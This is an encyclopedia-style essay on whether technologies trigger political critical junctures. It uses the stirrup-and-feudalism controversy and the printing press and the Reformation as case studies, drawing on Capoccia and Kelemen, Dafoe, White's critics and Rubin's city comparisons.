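# Technological revolutions as triggers of political turning points

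## What it would mean for a technology to trigger a political turning point

A political turning point is a short period in which a society remakes some of its institutions (its laws, offices, parties or form of government) in a way that lasts. The familiar causes are wars, revolutions and depressions, but historians and social scientists have also pointed to technology. One well-known thesis traces European feudalism to the stirrup. Some researchers now expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and its capabilities rise very fast, to make political institutions open to change again. Such claims are hard to check because politics is always changing and one can find an invention in the few decades before almost any reform.

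### Critical junctures

Political scientists call such a period a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". In ordinary times, economic, cultural and organizational constraints limit leaders to a narrow set of options. In a juncture those constraints loosen, and the choices leaders then make are hard to undo because people invest and plan around them, an effect called path dependence. The rule of the road is a small example. After some years of uncertainty, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of the continent.

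Whether a period is short enough to count as a juncture depends on how much later the outcome occurs. A decade can count for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one the following year. Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture is always specific to a particular institution. A crisis may break up a country's party system without changing its form of government, so testing the claim that a technology "transformed politics" requires naming the institution it transformed.

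A period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changes, as long as leaders seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss. Collier and Munck (2022) write in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* that most scholars reserve the term "critical juncture" for large, abrupt changes. Near misses are still worth including, because studying only the technologies that were followed by upheaval cannot show how often upheaval did not follow.

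A cause that builds up slowly can produce a sudden outcome once it passes some threshold. Capoccia and Kelemen do not count such a tipping point as a critical juncture, because the outcome had been growing steadily more likely and no single moment gave anyone unusual power over it. This restriction is a particular problem for technology. Many technologies spread over generations, and their political effects could easily be cumulative in this way. To show that one of them triggered a critical juncture, a historian has to find a datable event during its spread, such as a lost battle, after which leaders had options they had lacked before.

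Their rough formula for how critical a juncture was brings out the same difficulty. Let p₀ be the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, p₁ its probability afterwards, t₀ the length of the juncture, and t₁ the time from its end to the outcome. The score is then:

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − ln p₁) × ln(t₁ / t₀)

Suppose five years of upheaval raise the probability of some constitutional outcome a century later from 0.2 to 0.8. Capoccia and Kelemen's score would then be about 1.5. If the upheaval lasted fifty years instead, the score would be about 0.3. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect anyone to calculate real scores, which is sensible because nobody knows the probabilities.

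### What loosens the old order and what shapes the new one

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009; final version 2012) distinguishes two kinds of cause that a critical juncture needs. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on political choice. While those constraints are loose, productive conditions determine which institutions emerge, so they account for the differences between countries.

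In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring islands each have a guild of pilots that controls the harbour, because only its members know the shoals, and this control lets the guild name the governor. Then an instrument maker starts to sell a cheap depth-sounder, and any captain can bring a ship in without a pilot. Within a few years both guilds have lost their power. This loss is the permissive condition, and it leaves open who will govern next. On the first island, the merchants already meet in an assembly, which takes over the harbour dues and elects a governor. The second island has a navy but no assembly, and an admiral takes over the dues. The assembly and the navy are productive conditions. Twenty years later, pensions, loans and careers depend on each arrangement, so neither island can easily go back.

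The depth-sounder helps explain why both islands changed governments when they did, but since both had the same device, it cannot explain why one began holding elections and the other came under an admiral's rule.

### Four roles for a technology

The depth-sounder was a trigger in the sense that it made a political turning point possible. A technology might also cause one by itself, amplify a conflict already under way, or result from political choices.

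A technology is a sufficient cause of a political outcome if adopting it always brings about that outcome, whatever else is true of the society. This is the most ambitious claim and the easiest to refute, since it fails if even one society adopts the technology without that outcome. The admiral is a counterexample to the theory that depth-sounders bring elected government.

To show that a technology was a permissive condition, researchers need to look at places or periods without it. For the depth-sounder, they would check whether merchants had earlier demanded the same reform and failed, and whether similar islands that never bought one kept their guilds. If a third island ended its pilots' power in the same decade without any new instrument, something else probably loosened the constraint on the other two.

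An amplifier makes an existing quarrel bigger or faster. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* summarizes the account of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a juncture as a shock that upsets the balance of power and magnifies small existing differences between countries. The main evidence for this role is chronology. The parties and their demands should be visible before the technology is, and places that had the technology without the quarrel should have stayed calm. An amplifier can be very hard to tell from a permissive condition, because the surviving records may not show whether the winning side would have won anyway, later or on a smaller scale.

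The fourth possibility is that politics led to the technology. A government may fund or shape a technology because of what it already wants. A common example is Paris's straight boulevards, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Politics explains the technology if the reform came first, or if archives show that officials ordered the technology to serve a settled policy.

García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, judge an event's causal importance by how close it came to being necessary for the outcome and how close it came to being sufficient. Judging either requires a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened otherwise. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the counterfactual for one country may be the actual history of another, so comparing countries can supply much of the evidence. The comparison is weaker when the cases occur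 at different times, because leaders in the later ones may have watched the earlier ones and adjusted.

A deeper problem is that places which adopt a technology early tend to be unusual already. They may be richer, for example, and wealth might have changed their politics anyway. Economists often deal with this by using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose the depth-sounder needs a crystal from a single quarry, so ports near the quarry got depth-sounders sooner for reasons unrelated to their politics. If politics then changed sooner in those ports, the depth-sounder is the likely reason. The inference fails if distance from the quarry affected politics in any other way, for example because pamphlets also spread along the quarry road, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

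### Technological determinism and the constructivist reply

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society largely regardless of what people choose. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Later writers went further. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote of technology as autonomous, and the French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under pressure to choose whatever works best.

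A later generation of sociologists and historians, the constructivists, responded by studying how particular technologies came about. They found that people's interests and ideas shaped the technologies, and that many attempts led nowhere. Early makers of the bicycle and the aeroplane had competing visions of what they were making, and the designs that won were not inevitable. Constructivists also wanted to hold adopters morally responsible for their decisions, since adopters can easily excuse themselves by saying they had no choice.

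The reply seriously weakens the idea that a technology can be a sufficient cause, but it does less to explain why, over long periods, so many societies ended up with much the same tools. Even so, *technological determinism* became a critic's term. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that his doctoral department had treated it as a straw man, a view no serious person held.

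### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe's answer, first published in 2015, gives determinism a cause that doesn't require machines to have a will. He responds to the old objection that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and grows richer or stronger in war, the others must adopt it too or lose resources and territory to that group. After enough rounds of this competition, most of the surviving societies are ones that adopted the technology and the institutions it needed, even if hardly anyone wanted that result.

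Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for well over two centuries, the country turned away from firearms. In his telling, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, which brought in a new government under the emperor that set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Japan's refusal had lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone, and the sea had helped keep them away.

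The Japanese case supports the mechanism, within limits. Perry's ships made the old order untenable, which was the permissive condition, and the productive conditions followed as rival Japanese groups fought over what should replace it. Dafoe chose Japan because the case is unusually clear. Elsewhere, leaders mostly see the threat coming and adopt new technology before anyone attacks, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether competition or an ideology of national greatness moved them. Dafoe acknowledges this methodological problem and also that military competition has weakened in the modern era, so a secure country today may face much less pressure than the Tokugawa did.

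Dafoe tries to reconcile the two camps by appealing to scale. Scholars who study technology up close, through diaries and design meetings, tend to reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study centuries tend to reach determinist ones. He compares them to students of water. Some explain ripples by wind or thrown stones, while another notices that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. The observer of the Moon is right about tides even without knowing the mechanism, but can't explain ripples that way.

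*Rise of the War Machines*, a statistical analysis of pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years, found that world population, contact between regions and enabling advances such as iron-working and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology. The population, territory and sophistication of government of individual states played no major role. At that scale, then, military technology does not seem to be the product of any one state's choices. The finding covers only the origins of military technology, so its later effects on politics remain an open question.

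Critical junctures last years rather than centuries and depend on what particular leaders decide, so they are closer to short-term events than to long-run trends. A technology may make a broad outcome almost unavoidable over three hundred years while doing little to determine when it happens or what form it takes in any one country.

### Measuring the lag

Institutions take time to adjust even under pressure, a delay that the American sociologist William F. Ogburn named "cultural lag" in 1922. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains his reasoning that the parts of a culture are connected, so a change in one requires changes in the others. In modern times, he argued, technology usually changes first and institutions then adapt. His classic example, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, was the car, which could travel much faster than existing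 roads allowed until better roads were built. Ogburn thought other parts of a culture could also change first, and cited early Buddhism in India as a case in which religion drove the other changes.

Floyd Allport, who reviewed Ogburn's *Social Change* in 1924, admired its treatment of lag but faulted Ogburn for writing about culture as if it were separate from human action. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records a more lasting complaint, that the concept of lag is subjective. That seems right, since a factory owner and an injured worker will not agree on the year in which the law caught up with the factory.

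Dated events leave less room for that disagreement, and two measures use them. Both count time from first wide use, the year in which people other than the inventors and their backers begin to use the technology regularly in the society under study. If only one government has the technology, as with some weapons, both count from when that government first uses or deploys it.

The time to first response ends when the first binding rule on the technology's effects comes into force, or when the first public body set up to deal with those effects begins work. Speeches, failed bills and voluntary codes do not count as a first response. The time to settlement, or settlement lag, ends when the main contenders stop trying to overturn the arrangements. The arrangements must then survive a change of government or last a generation, but those years only test whether the date is right and do not count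 toward the lag.

Suppose captains on the first island commonly use depth-sounders by year 0, and the assembly passes its harbour law in year 4. The guild tries to get the harbour back until year 19, then gives up, and the law is still in force after everyone who voted for it has died. The first response took four years and settlement took nineteen. If the guild had won in year 18, the first response would still have taken four years, but the dispute would not yet have been settled.

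## The stirrup and the origins of feudalism

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup, a footrest hung from each side of a saddle, led to feudalism among the eighth-century Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. In feudalism, in the textbook sense, a lord grants land (a fief) to a follower (a vassal), who swears loyalty and serves as a mounted warrior in return. Most lords were also someone else's vassal, so the grants formed a hierarchy from the king down to the poorest knight. Historians have examined White's thesis for more than sixty years, and most of it has not held up.

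### White's argument

White started from the work of Heinrich Brunner, a German legal historian who proposed in 1887 that feudalism was a by-product of the Franks' turn to cavalry. Brunner placed the turn at or just after the battle of Poitiers in 732, where the Frankish ruler Charles Martel drove off Muslim raiders from Spain. *War and Technology* (Roland, 2009) explains that White noticed Martel had begun to confiscate church land for his horsemen before the battle, so the battle could not have been the reason. White kept the rest of Brunner's account and looked for another motive. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) quotes White's conclusion that the answer lay "not in the documents but in archaeology".

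White argued that the stirrup had just reached the Franks and that Martel was the first to see its value. A rider braced by stirrups could hold a lance firmly and strike with the weight of a moving horse behind it, a technique called mounted shock combat. Martel therefore wanted many more horsemen, but warhorses, armour and training were expensive, so he took land from the Church and granted it to men who would fight on horseback. Feudal tenure grew out of those grants, and over the next two generations Martel's successors, the Carolingians, spread it across much of Europe.

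The argument has five steps: the stirrup arrives, it makes mounted shock combat possible, the cavalry this requires is expensive, Martel seizes land to pay for it, and feudal tenure follows. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right would be only about one in three.

### When the stirrup arrived

White believed that the stirrup came to the West through the Islamic world after 700. Archaeologists now date its arrival considerably earlier. *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more* (Penn, Russell and Wilson, 2021) traces the stirrup to fourth-century China. The *Strategikon*, a Byzantine military manual that most scholars date to between 582 and 602, includes an instruction for cavalrymen to attach two iron stirrups to their saddles. The Avars, a steppe people who had settled in the Carpathian basin,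 left hundreds of stirrups in their graves from about 600 onwards. A few have also turned up in Frankish burials in the Rhineland, some as early as the late sixth century. Some people in Frankish territory therefore had stirrups more than a century before Martel could have discovered their value.

A few finds do not show that stirrups were common, and the evidence that they were points to a date too late for White's thesis. Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* quotes the military historian Matthew Bennett, who concluded from pictures that the stirrup was not used in the West until at least the middle of the ninth century. Taken literally, that conflicts with the Rhineland burials, but the two kinds of evidence are consistent if a few riders had stirrups early and most did without them for a long time. Neither suggests that riders suddenly adopted the stirrup in the 730s.

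Peter Sawyer had complained as early as 1963, in a review he wrote with Rodney Hilton, that White's archaeological evidence was thin. Some of White's dating was also indirect. He treated the appearance of crossbars on Frankish lances as a sign of stirrups because, as a University of Houston summary explains, a crossbar stopped a lance driven by a horse's momentum from going through the victim. This reasoning is close to circular, since it assumes that stirrups had changed the way men fought, which is what White was trying to prove.

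Few early stirrups have been found. Before publishing a new find from Aphrodisias, in what is now Turkey, Penn and colleagues counted no more than seven stirrups of the sixth or seventh century from the whole Byzantine empire. Rope and leather stirrups would mostly have rotted away. But more early finds would not support White's argument, because they would only make the stirrup older.

### What the stirrup did for a rider

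Riders can test White's claim that shock combat needed stirrups. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle with four tall horns that grip the rider's thighs. Ann Hyland, a historian and professional rider, tried one on her own horse and found she could thrust effectively with a spear without stirrups. Gans (2002), in *The great stirrup controversy*, therefore calls stirrups "a convenience and not a necessity" for this kind of fighting.

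In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured how hard a rider could strike with a lance and found that stirrups added less than 30 percent. The war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century, which historians do not credit with a social revolution, doubled the energy that reached the target.

These experiments show what a skilled rider could do, which may differ from what an army could teach its recruits. Penn and colleagues think the Byzantines may have adopted stirrups partly because they needed to train men quickly in difficult kinds of mounted combat. That is probably the best case for the stirrup's military importance, but it fits poorly with White's argument. If stirrups made riding easier to learn, they do little to explain why a new class of full-time warriors was needed, although horses and armour would still have been expensive.

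Shock combat also seems to have developed late. On the Bayeux Tapestry, made about 1080, some Norman riders hold the lance horizontally, as shock combat requires, but others throw it or stab downwards, and not all of them have stirrups. According to Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *The Technological Advantages of the Stirrup*, some historians think that shock combat took its full form only around the First Crusade, at the end of the eleventh century, more than three hundred years after Martel's death. Others argue that it also needed a second strap to hold the saddle in place, which apparently came in the twelfth century.

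### How Martel's armies fought

In 1970, the historians Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach separately published the most damaging criticisms. Both went back to the written sources and concluded that cavalry was not the decisive part of Martel's forces. *Warfare and society in the Carolingian Ostmark* (2010) summarizes their central point that mounted shock combat would have been impractical in many circumstances. Bachrach's *Charles Martel, Mounted Shock Combat, the Stirrup, and Feudalism* gives examples of operations against fortified places, where a lance charge is of little use. Martel's son Pepin, during his reign, sent a force to surround the city of Narbonne in 752 and attacked a stronghold in Saxony the next year.

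Even at Poitiers, the battle at the centre of Brunner's theory, Martel's Franks fought entirely on foot. Gassmann (2018), in *Combat Training for Horse and Rider in the Early Middle Ages*, also rejects the idea that the Carolingians revived cavalry after a long absence. European armies had fielded it continuously since late Roman times, so it is hard to present as the product of a new invention. In his view, the typical Carolingian soldier was highly trained and could fight on horseback or on foot as ordered. He thinks cavalry often decided field battles, but these were rare.

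White's claim about cost is better supported. Horsemen were expensive, and Gassmann's work on training strengthens that point, since the manoeuvres in the sources required constant practice and considerable organization. The seizures of church land also took place, but there is no reason to connect them to the stirrup. A ruler can reward followers with land whether they ride or walk, and Brunner's own research had confirmed that the Merovingians, the Frankish dynasty before the Carolingians, were already granting land in this way, so part of the outcome existed before its supposed cause.

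### Stirrups without feudalism

Other peoples had both stirrups and armoured cavalry but did not become feudal. The Byzantine empire used them in a professional army. In Khurasan, in the east of the Islamic world, a governor ordered his troops to adopt iron stirrups at the end of the seventh century. Sloan complains that White ignored such cases, and the heavy cavalry that fought effectively without stirrups long before 700.

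These comparisons refute the claim that the stirrup was a sufficient cause of feudalism. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it only made feudalism possible. On that reading, the stirrup led to professional cavalry in an empire that could pay soldiers and to vassalage in a kingdom with a weak central government. Sawyer replied that the stirrup made new methods of fighting "possible, not inevitable", so it could not by itself explain why anyone adopted them. In this comparison, differences between governments explain most of the difference in outcomes.

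Several rival explanations for the rise of cavalry and feudalism do not depend on the stirrup. The German military historian Hans Delbrück argued in 1900 that Frankish cavalry grew out of the social order. He thought good infantry needs a society that teaches men to act as a group, whereas Frankish warriors preferred to fight as individual heroes and so took up the most powerful way for one man to fight, which was on horseback. More recently, the historian Stephen Morillo has argued that cavalry rose to prominence because rulers of the period had little ability to recruit and train good infantry. Others have explained feudalism as a response to Viking and Magyar raids in the ninth century, when each district needed armed men close at hand.

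### Whether feudalism was one thing

White's argument also depends on feudalism having been a single system with a beginning, which many medievalists now doubt. The term combines a form of land tenure, a personal oath and a way of raising soldiers, and these need not have appeared together. *Lehnrecht und Verfassung im deutschen Hochmittelalter* (Kroeschell 1998) discusses the historian Susan Reynolds's criticism of feudal concepts and of the legal institutions they are supposed to describe. Even in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, long after Martel, the system is hard to find in some places. Kalla's study of the lands of the bishops of Bamberg in those centuries is titled *Ein Bistum ohne Lehnswesen und Vasallen* ("a bishopric without feudal tenure and vassals").

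If the oath, the tenure and the military service each developed at its own pace, there is no single event for the stirrup to have triggered. Historians also cannot calculate a settlement lag, because they cannot identify the year when stirrups came into wide use among the Franks or the year when feudalism was settled. The French historian Philippe Contamine, whose account many specialists prefer to White's, describes cavalry growing slowly and unevenly over several centuries. That would be the kind of gradual change that Capoccia and Kelemen exclude from critical junctures.

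### The case for White

White's defenders say his critics attacked a cruder thesis than the one he wrote. The military historian Alex Roland points out that White called the stirrup a "catalyst" and never said it created feudalism out of nothing. A catalyst produces a result only when the other ingredients are present, so we would expect a different outcome in Byzantium, where the ingredients were different. White's book also compares technology to an open door that people may choose not to enter. He later wrote in the essay *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages* that historical explanation is "seldom a matter of one billiard ball striking another".

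Roland's fullest reassessment is *Once More into the Stirrups* (2003). Hemming, in *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, summarizes it as recommending that people keep reading White, but with caution. The stirrup chapter began as a public lecture, a form that encourages exaggeration, and Roland thinks White wrote too well for his own good. John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *Revisiting Stirrups*, draws a more generous lesson from Roland, that critics who corrected White's errors also confirmed the importance of his question.

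Roland is right that White was no simple determinist, although White's wording invited the charge. In the chapter's closing passage, he writes that the "requirements of the new mode of warfare" found expression in a society ruled by landed warriors, which leaves little room for anyone to decline the new technology. The larger difficulty is that even a catalyst has to be present at the right time and have some effect. Bullough and Bachrach's evidence about Martel's armies counts against the stirrup as a catalyst as much as against the stirrup as the sole cause. White never answered them, and according to Kelly DeVries's survey of the dispute, no other historian had defended his causal claim by 1992. The claim survives mainly in teaching. Hemming found a version of it in a respected undergraduate textbook published in 2021.

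### Four tests for a technological explanation

The dispute suggests four tests for any claim that a technology changed a political order.

1. Date the adoption. The date that matters is when use became common, and the evidence for it must not depend on the supposed effect, as White's crossbars did. White himself used this test well against Brunner, when he showed that the land seizures began before the battle that was meant to explain them.

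2. Show the mechanism at work. If White was right, there should be eighth-century campaigns that lancers decided, or land grants that Martel made because he wanted men to fight in the new way. The sources instead describe sieges and an army that fought its most famous battle on foot.

3. Find places that had the technology without the outcome. Anyone who answers such cases by calling the technology a catalyst should name the other ingredients and check that they were present where the outcome occurred and absent where it did not. Otherwise no case could ever count against the claim.

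4. Find the outcome without the technology. Historians can easily neglect this test, because anyone who begins with an invention tends to study the places that used it. For the stirrup, a possible case is England before the Norman Conquest. David Edge and John Paddock, two historians of arms and armour, credit King Canute's England with one of the most formidable feudal defence systems in Europe. Yet the English, who knew of stirrups, did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. The case is only as strong as the word "feudal", but if Edge and Paddock use it correctly, a feudal army did not need stirrups.

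## The printing press and the Reformation

Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, began to print with movable metal type. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, wrote ninety-five theses against indulgences, which the Catholic Church granted to donors with the promise of reducing the punishment for their sins. The quarrel split western Christianity, and Luther later gave printing much of the credit for spreading his message. But in 1958 the historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin rejected "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press" (quoted in Rubin 2012, *Printing and Protestants*). The dates are much firmer than those for the stirrup, and enough records survive to compare hundreds of cities.

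### Cheaper and faster copies

A scribe had to write out every copy of a book, whereas a printer set the type once. *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), an early draft of a study, gives the costs of one edition. In 1483 the Ripoli press spent three florins on typesetting for every twenty pages of Plato's dialogues, then printed almost 1,000 copies. A good scribe could charge one florin for a single copy of twenty pages. Leaving aside paper, ink and labour at the press, typesetting was therefore cheaper from the fourth copy onwards.

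In a 2019 article for LSE Business Review, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7 percent after allowing for changes in content and format. At the higher rate, a book's price would fall by about 70 percent in fifty years. Rubin cites a larger fall of around 85 percent, which he attributes partly to cheaper paper and oil-based ink.

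Speed mattered as much as price for short works. The historian Andrew Pettegree writes in *Print and the Reformation* that a printer who received a single copy of a pamphlet from another town could reset the text and have it on sale in two days.

### Why the Reformation did not come sooner

Some 65 years separate Gutenberg's invention from Luther's theses, and for most of that time the press served the Church well. Early printers produced the books that scholars urged on them, along with familiar medieval titles, and soon had more copies than customers. Pettegree writes that most early ventures went bankrupt. The survivors moved to the big commercial cities and relied on orders from the Church and the state. About half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were Bibles, sermons, liturgical books or devotional tracts. Indulgence certificates were the best jobs for printers, because they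 needed only one side of a sheet and went to a single client who paid cash. Several leading German printers produced material for the indulgence campaign of 1515 and were printing Luther's works four years later.

In the three years after his Ninety-five Theses, Luther published 65 original works, about half of them shorter than eight pages and many in German. Few people could read well, but preachers and literate neighbours could read pamphlets aloud to others. By the time Luther appeared before the imperial assembly at Worms in April 1521, printers had issued 615 editions of his works. Wittenberg's presses produced about eight books a year before 1517 and averaged ninety a year over the next thirty years.

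Printing and the Reformation influenced each other. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023), in *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, find that only a third of works printed in the Empire in the decade before 1517 were in a vernacular language such as German. In the following decade, vernacular religious printing grew much faster in cities that became Protestant than in those that stayed Catholic. The difference in growth equalled half the earlier level of such printing. Latin printing showed no such difference. A historian who finds more German pamphlets in Protestant towns could therefore easily mistake an effect of the Reformation for its cause.

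Luther also needed protection and a public free to act on what it read. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of territories covering most of central Europe, provided both, because local princes sheltered him and many cities largely governed themselves. In the 1520s and 1530s, city councils had to decide whether to appoint reforming preachers, abolish the old services and take over Church property. Of the 65 imperial cities, which answered to no prince below the emperor, 50 accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Cologne rejected it, although it was a larger printing centre than most of them. These decisions fit the definition of a critical juncture well, because identifiable people made a choice within a few years and their successors lived with it for centuries.

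### Eisenstein and Johns

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case for the press as a cause of change in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that historians had badly underrated the move from script to print. Copying by hand added errors each time, but print gave scholars in distant cities the same text, map or table, and they could send in corrections for the next edition. A text that existed in hundreds of copies was also hard to lose or suppress. She thought print changed readers' loyalties too, since people could quietly support a cause that had no advocate in their own parish.

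Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that the printing press did not by itself make books reliable. Early modern booksellers sold pirated, altered and falsely attributed editions, so readers had good reason to doubt a book's title page. In Johns's account, print became trustworthy only after printers, booksellers and bodies such as the Stationers' Company, the London book trade's guild, spent generations developing ways to vouch for it.

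Wittenberg's books support Johns on this point. Pettegree describes how the painter Lucas Cranach designed title pages that displayed Luther's name and the word "Wittenberg" inside an elegant frame, which let buyers recognize genuine editions. Printers elsewhere soon counterfeited the frames. But Rubin answers that the link between the press and the Reformation depends on how fast printers could reproduce a text, and here he seems right, because a careless reprint of an eight-page attack on the pope would spread the argument almost as well as a perfect one. Johns's objection is stronger against Eisenstein's claims about science, where a wrong digit in a table matters.

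### Rubin's comparison of cities

Rubin used data on 756 cities in western and central Europe to test the old thesis that printing helped spread the Reformation. He recorded whether each city had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. By 1600, about 30 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35 percent of those without one. This difference counts against the thesis only at first sight, because printers had settled where the customers were, in large towns, university towns and the seats of bishops, and bishops' seats tended to stay Catholic.

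Rubin then compared cities that were alike in size, political status, trade, region and distance from Luther's Wittenberg and from Zürich, the centre of the Swiss Reformation. Among these cities, an early press raised the chance of being Protestant by 11 percentage points in 1600 and by 9 in 1560, but had no effect in 1530. This pattern is odd if pamphlets had their effect in the first years. Rubin suspected that the effect was hidden by something he could not measure, such as a literate clergy that attracted printers and also resisted Luther.

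To get around this, he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's associates kept the alloy for casting type secret for decades, and the craft spread outwards from Mainz as they left to set up their own shops. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get an early press, for reasons that Rubin thought had nothing to do with its later religion. With this instrument, the estimated effect of a press in the 2012 draft rose to 52.1 percentage points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. Rubin attributes the decline over time to the arrival of presses in more cities, the growing role of politics and the Catholic Counter-Reformation. The abstract of the published article, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014), gives only the result for 1600, that an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by "at minimum 29 percentage points".

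### Whether distance from Mainz is a sound instrument

In Rubin's draft, distance from Mainz predicts the location of presses strongly enough to pass the usual statistical threshold, though only barely in the 1530 sample. To rule out other ways distance could have affected religion, he checked that it did not predict which cities were free, had a bishop or were growing quickly before the Reformation.

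The archbishop of Mainz was one of the princes who elected the emperor, and he issued the instructions for the indulgence campaign that provoked Luther. Towns closer to Mainz may have seen more of that campaign, or felt more pressure from him to stay Catholic. These influences would push the estimate in opposite directions, and no one has measured either.

*A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) gives more reason for caution. It used the same instrument on a slightly different set of 764 cities, and its estimates do not decline over the century.

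| Year | Rubin, without the instrument | Rubin, with the instrument | Boerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0 | 52 | 33 |
| 1560 | 9 | 44 | 42 |
| 1600 | 11 | 29 | 36 |

*Estimated effect of a press by 1500 on the chance that a city was Protestant, in percentage points.*

Boerner and colleagues also found that independent cities, which were more likely to turn Protestant, lay somewhat closer to Mainz. They adjusted for this, but a good instrument should not have this kind of link. When they allowed for similarities among cities in the same territory, the estimates for 1560 and 1600 were no longer statistically significant. In a separate sample of 126 German-speaking cities, the instrument failed altogether because cities near Mainz were no more likely than the others to have a press.

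In Rubin's own draft, the margin of error for the 1600 figure runs from about 1 point to about 56, and another standard estimation method made the figure slightly negative. "At minimum" is therefore too strong. The evidence supports a positive effect, most convincingly in the first decades, but does not establish its size precisely.

### Clocks and competing printers

Boerner and colleagues mainly studied why presses appeared where they did. They found that towns with a public mechanical clock by 1450 were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clockmakers were often locksmiths or goldsmiths, and making a press required similar skill with metal. Clocks did not appear at random either, so the study uses solar eclipses as an instrumental variable. It argues that people in places that saw two eclipses within a century became more interested in astronomy and built astronomical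 instruments, from which the clock developed.

The argument is ingenious but depends on a long chain of inference. In a sample of mostly small German towns, the estimates implied that a clock raised the chance of having a press by 162 to 238 percentage points, an impossible result that the study attributes to weak instruments. Its broader finding, that early presses went to towns that already had unusually skilled craftsmen, is more plausible. Some of the apparent effect of the press may therefore come from older differences between towns.

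A town's press could serve either side. Catholics and Protestants both printed heavily, although *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that Protestants printed more, especially in the vernacular. In Erfurt, one publisher issued both Luther's works and the papal bull condemning him.

Dittmar and Seabold, in *New media and competition*, argue that the spread of Protestant ideas depended on the number of rival printers in a city. They classified religious publications as Protestant or Catholic from the wording of their long titles. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517, and those cities were also more likely to pass laws reforming worship, schools and poor relief. To separate the effect of competition from that of a town's general prosperity, they used the deaths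 of printers, which broke up local cartels and drew in newcomers at more or less random times.

Their early draft suggests how this worked. City councils mostly opposed the reformers at first, and they were good customers for official printing. A town's only printer could lose that business by publishing Luther. In towns with several printers, one usually held the council's contract, so the others had less to lose. LSE Business Review's summary of the research adds that each new firm cut local book prices by a quarter, so printers had a strong reason to look for something their rivals were not selling.

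This evidence is stronger than the comparison of cities with and without a press, because it shows who had a motive to print Luther's works and traces the effect through to a political decision. It also separates two kinds of cause. The press was a permissive condition, because it weakened the Church's control over what people could read, while competition among printers was a productive condition that helped determine which cities broke with Rome.

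### Presses without a Reformation

The clearest cases of printing without a religious break are in Europe itself. Boerner and colleagues' list of the ten cities that printed the most before 1500 includes Venice, Paris, Rome, Cologne, Lyon and Milan, all of which were still Catholic in 1600.

China and Korea had printing long before Europe but went through no break comparable to the Reformation, so the press alone was not enough to cause religious upheaval. Chinese craftsmen were printing books from carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and in the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Korean Buddhists printed with metal type in 1377, decades before Gutenberg. Movable type saved less labour in China because Chinese writing needs thousands of characters, but woodblocks were cheap and the country had a large commercial book trade. The absence of a single church controlling the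 path to salvation may have mattered more, because a pamphleteer had no equivalent of the pope to attack. In Korea the court controlled most metal type and used it to print small editions for officials and scholars, largely in classical Chinese.

In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish printers worked in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenian printers from 1567, but the first press for Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s, after the sultan permitted Ibrahim Müteferrika to print non-religious books. Historians often cite a ban by Sultan Bayezid II in 1485, though the evidence comes from later European writers and some scholars doubt that the ban existed. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Rubin argued in 2012 that sultans relied on religious scholars for their legitimacy and so had little reason to allow a technology that would weaken those scholars. If so, Ottoman rulers prevented a possible political opening.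 But comparing the empire with Germany cannot show what printing would have done there, since the two also differed in religion, law and government.

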